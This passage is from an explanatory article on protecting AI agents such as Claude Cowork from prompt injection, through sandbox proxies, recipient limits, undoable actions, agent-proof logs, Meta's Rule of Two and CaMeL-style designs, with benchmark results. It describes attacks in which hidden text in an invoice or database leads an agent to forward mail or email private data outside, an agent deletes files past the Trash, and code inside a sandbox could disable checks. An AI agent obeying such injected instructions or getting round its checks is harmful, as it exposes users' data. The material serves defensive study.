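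The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software. Code that took over the whole virtual machine might therefore be able to disable the check, as NebuSec's researchers could with Muse's Sentinel. In cloud sessions, traffic also passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the sandbox cannot bypass, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

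Data can also leave through a mail connector. In Cowork's cloud sessions, requests to connectors come from Anthropic's servers, not the sandbox, so a list of approved web addresses does not limit who can receive an email. The connector or the mail service would need its own list of permitted recipients, which in the invoice task could contain only the supplier.

Web access needs a limit too, since an agent can leak text by putting it in the address of a page it opens. One remedy proposed in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is to let an agent open only addresses from trusted sources, and none it composed itself. This prevents such leaks, but it also stops the agent from following links in unfamiliar emails or searching a site by building the address of a results page.

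### Actions the user can undo

Deleting a file by hand usually moves it to the Trash, but a command can bypass the Trash, as happened with the photographs, so a user can't count on being able to undo an agent's deletions. Cowork's mode without deletion is more dependable because it doesn't depend on which method the model uses. However, it also prevents some jobs, such as deleting duplicates to free up space.

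An agent that can write to a file can replace its contents with something useless without deleting the file. The user then needs an earlier version that the agent cannot reach. A backup disk that is always connected gives limited protection against an agent with Full Disk Access. A disconnected disk is safer, but it contains only what the user had copied to it when they last unplugged it.

Many mail programs can hold an outgoing message for some seconds so the sender can cancel it. This helps a person who notices a mistake just after clicking, but not someone who has left an agent to work alone. Holding replies for an hour would give the user a real chance to check them, but it would slow correspondence. The agent must also be unable to bypass the delay. If the mail program imposes it, a connector that sends directly through the mail service may avoid it.

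Reversible actions are most useful against ordinary mistakes. Isolation and outbound limits would not catch a mistake made inside the permitted folder or in a message to the permitted recipient. Undoing an action is little help once someone has read private data, such as Robb's address.

### Logs the agent cannot edit

A log lets the user find out which files to restore, which credentials to replace and whom to warn. An agent that can run commands under the user's account can generally change any file the user can, including the log. The software therefore has to send each entry to another account or machine as the event happens.

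According to an earlier Anthropic help page, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs. By October 2026, Anthropic's compliance records for organisations included Cowork. Administrators can also export events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring software. These tools are made for administrators, so they are less help to an individual user who wants to know what Claude did with a folder.

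Isolation makes independent logging harder. The virtual machine that keeps Claude away from the rest of a computer also hides its activity from a company's security software, and cloud sessions do not run on the company's machines. Anthropic acknowledges that logs an administrator retrieves afterwards are not the same as live monitoring. A log of the Cowork theft would have looked normal unless it identified the account that received the file.

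Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. A log that records the text of every message the agent reads is a second copy of those messages, and someone has to protect it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta offers developers a rule for deciding which limits an agent needs. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

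- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers changes such as deletions.

The invoice task has all three properties. Meta describes how to remove each one in a similar case, a mail assistant. The assistant could process only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could run without private data. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

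For the invoice, the last option fits best. An agent restricted to trusted senders would still read the supplier's message, and an attacker may have taken over the supplier's account or sent the supplier a document that it passed on. Without private data, the agent could not do the task. An agent that drafts the reply can still do most of the task. On a strict reading, saving the note is also a change, so the user should check it too, because a false amount could mislead someone later.

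Meta also allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. The agent could first look up the supplier's public details on the web without access to private data, then gain access to the mailbox after its outside connection is turned off. The switch has to be one-way, because an instruction from the web could remain in the context and take effect if the connection were turned back on.

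The rule's weakness here is that it relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties. Meta acknowledges that such designs can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, and that background processes are hard to fit into it because asking a person can be disruptive or ineffective. The rule is good for identifying dangerous combinations, but it does not make a combination of all three properties safe.

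### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to let an agent read untrusted text, use private data and act in the same task. It builds on a proposal by Willison from 2023 to divide the work between two models. One model plans and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads it but has no tools. Willison's division protects the choice of actions. CaMeL adds protection for the data that goes into them, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. It works as follows:

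1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fixes the steps, including any choices between them.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the program line by line, calls the tools. It stores the results without showing them to the planning model.
3. If a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter gives the text to the second, quarantined model. This model returns a value, such as an amount or a name.
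4. The interpreter keeps a label with each value, which records where it came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values went into which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Data can determine which of the planned branches the program takes, but it cannot add a step. Unlike training, this protection doesn't depend on a model recognising hidden instructions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution" before the CaMeL paper, which he considered the exception.

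#### The invoice under CaMeL

The planning model could turn the user's request into a program that finds the supplier's latest invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount, reads the budget figure, compares the two, saves a note and sends one of two replies. It would choose all of these steps before anything opens the invoice.

Suppose the small print contains an instruction to forward the last ten emails. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step for forwarding mail.

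The labels protect the budget figure, which only the user may read. If the reply to the supplier included the figure, the policy for sending mail would block the message because the supplier is not a permitted reader.

However, a strict version of this policy would also block a useful reply saying that the invoice exceeds the budget, because that reply depends on the private figure too. Somebody has to permit the release, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls declassification. If the system asks the user each time, approval prompts return, though they would be less frequent and much more specific.

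CaMeL also can't guarantee that the amount is right. Hidden text could make the quarantined model return a lower figure, and the program would then send the reply that accepts the invoice. A policy can require the recipient's address to come from the user's address book and not from the message. A policy that recognises a false amount is much harder to write, because the invoice is the only source for the amount.

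### What the protection costs in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated mail, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than a third of the ordinary tasks.

| Result on AgentDojo | CaMeL | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0 of 629 | Low, but not zero |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 (61%) |
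| Tasks completed during an attack | 195 of 629 (31%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |

These results come from researchers presenting SecureClaw, a defence that competes with CaMeL. They had to adapt CaMeL's published software to their set-up, which may have made it fail some tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's loss on the same tasks as comparatively modest. The 30% is therefore better evidence that the loss can be large than of how large it usually is.

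If the 629 attempts are treated as a sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, even though none succeeded. The design is a better reason for confidence because text that the planning model never receives cannot change its plan.

The tests provide less evidence about the labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with another design on AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, a workplace messaging service. Both resisted all 105 attacks even with the data policies switched off, so these attacks mainly tested the separation between planning and reading. With the policies on, the other design completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

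Developers also have to write those policies. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each tool having a correct and complete policy. A desktop agent with dozens of connectors would need many policies, and a missing rule in one could let data out.

#### Successors from 2026

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It models every path the plan's code could take and tests those paths against rules such as "no message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planning model, which repairs the plan. In the invoice task, this could catch an unsafe reply before the agent opens any email. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe plans.

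Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if every agent uses it. In their demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinating agent summarised the result, and a third agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. That agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

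Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The loss in completed tasks tended to be smaller with stronger models. The experiments used no data policies, so these figures too measure whether an attacker can change the agents' actions.

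#### Agents that operate the screen

A fixed plan is much harder to write for an agent that clicks through windows, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model plan in advance for many situations, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. They ran to more than 200 lines of code, so few users could check one before approving it.

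An unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the test tasks that software could check. With the fixed plans, the agent completed 31 of these (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The paper's claim of retaining up to 57% of performance is based on the second figure, but a user who needs an email sent once would not want the agent to make five attempts.

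Policies are also less useful when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A tool called "send email" has a clear meaning, while a click may log the user in or delete something, depending on its position. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead the agent to the wrong website without adding anything to its plan. They tested two kinds of additional checks and found attacks that got past both. Connectors with clearly defined functions are therefore easier to protect than an agent that works through windows, although such an agent can use more programs.

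### What a mail assistant would lose

A fixed plan suits the invoice because the user can describe the whole task in advance. With a request such as "deal with my inbox", the next steps depend on what the emails say. If a colleague asks for a file and a meeting, a useful assistant would find the file and propose a time. CaMeL has to treat the colleague's request as data, so it could summarise the email, but the user would have to turn the request into a new instruction.

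CaMeL again leaves the user as the weak point, because it treats whatever the user asks for as trusted. It would have treated the text that the Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code the same way.

One argument against accepting such losses is that models have become harder to fool. Anthropic reports that on a test by Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Both rates are far below those for Opus 4.5, though the tests may not be directly comparable. The newer rates may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but they are less reassuring for a mailbox with medical letters.

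For the invoice, simpler limits provide much of CaMeL's protection. With a read-only budget folder, no web access and permission to draft mail but not send it, an agent could still be tricked by a hidden instruction into writing a false note or a misleading draft, but it could not send the mailbox to a stranger. An assistant that answers mail on its own, however, has to read strangers' messages, know the user's affairs and send replies. Its maker can restrict the recipients or delay outgoing mail, but either limit makes the assistant less useful.
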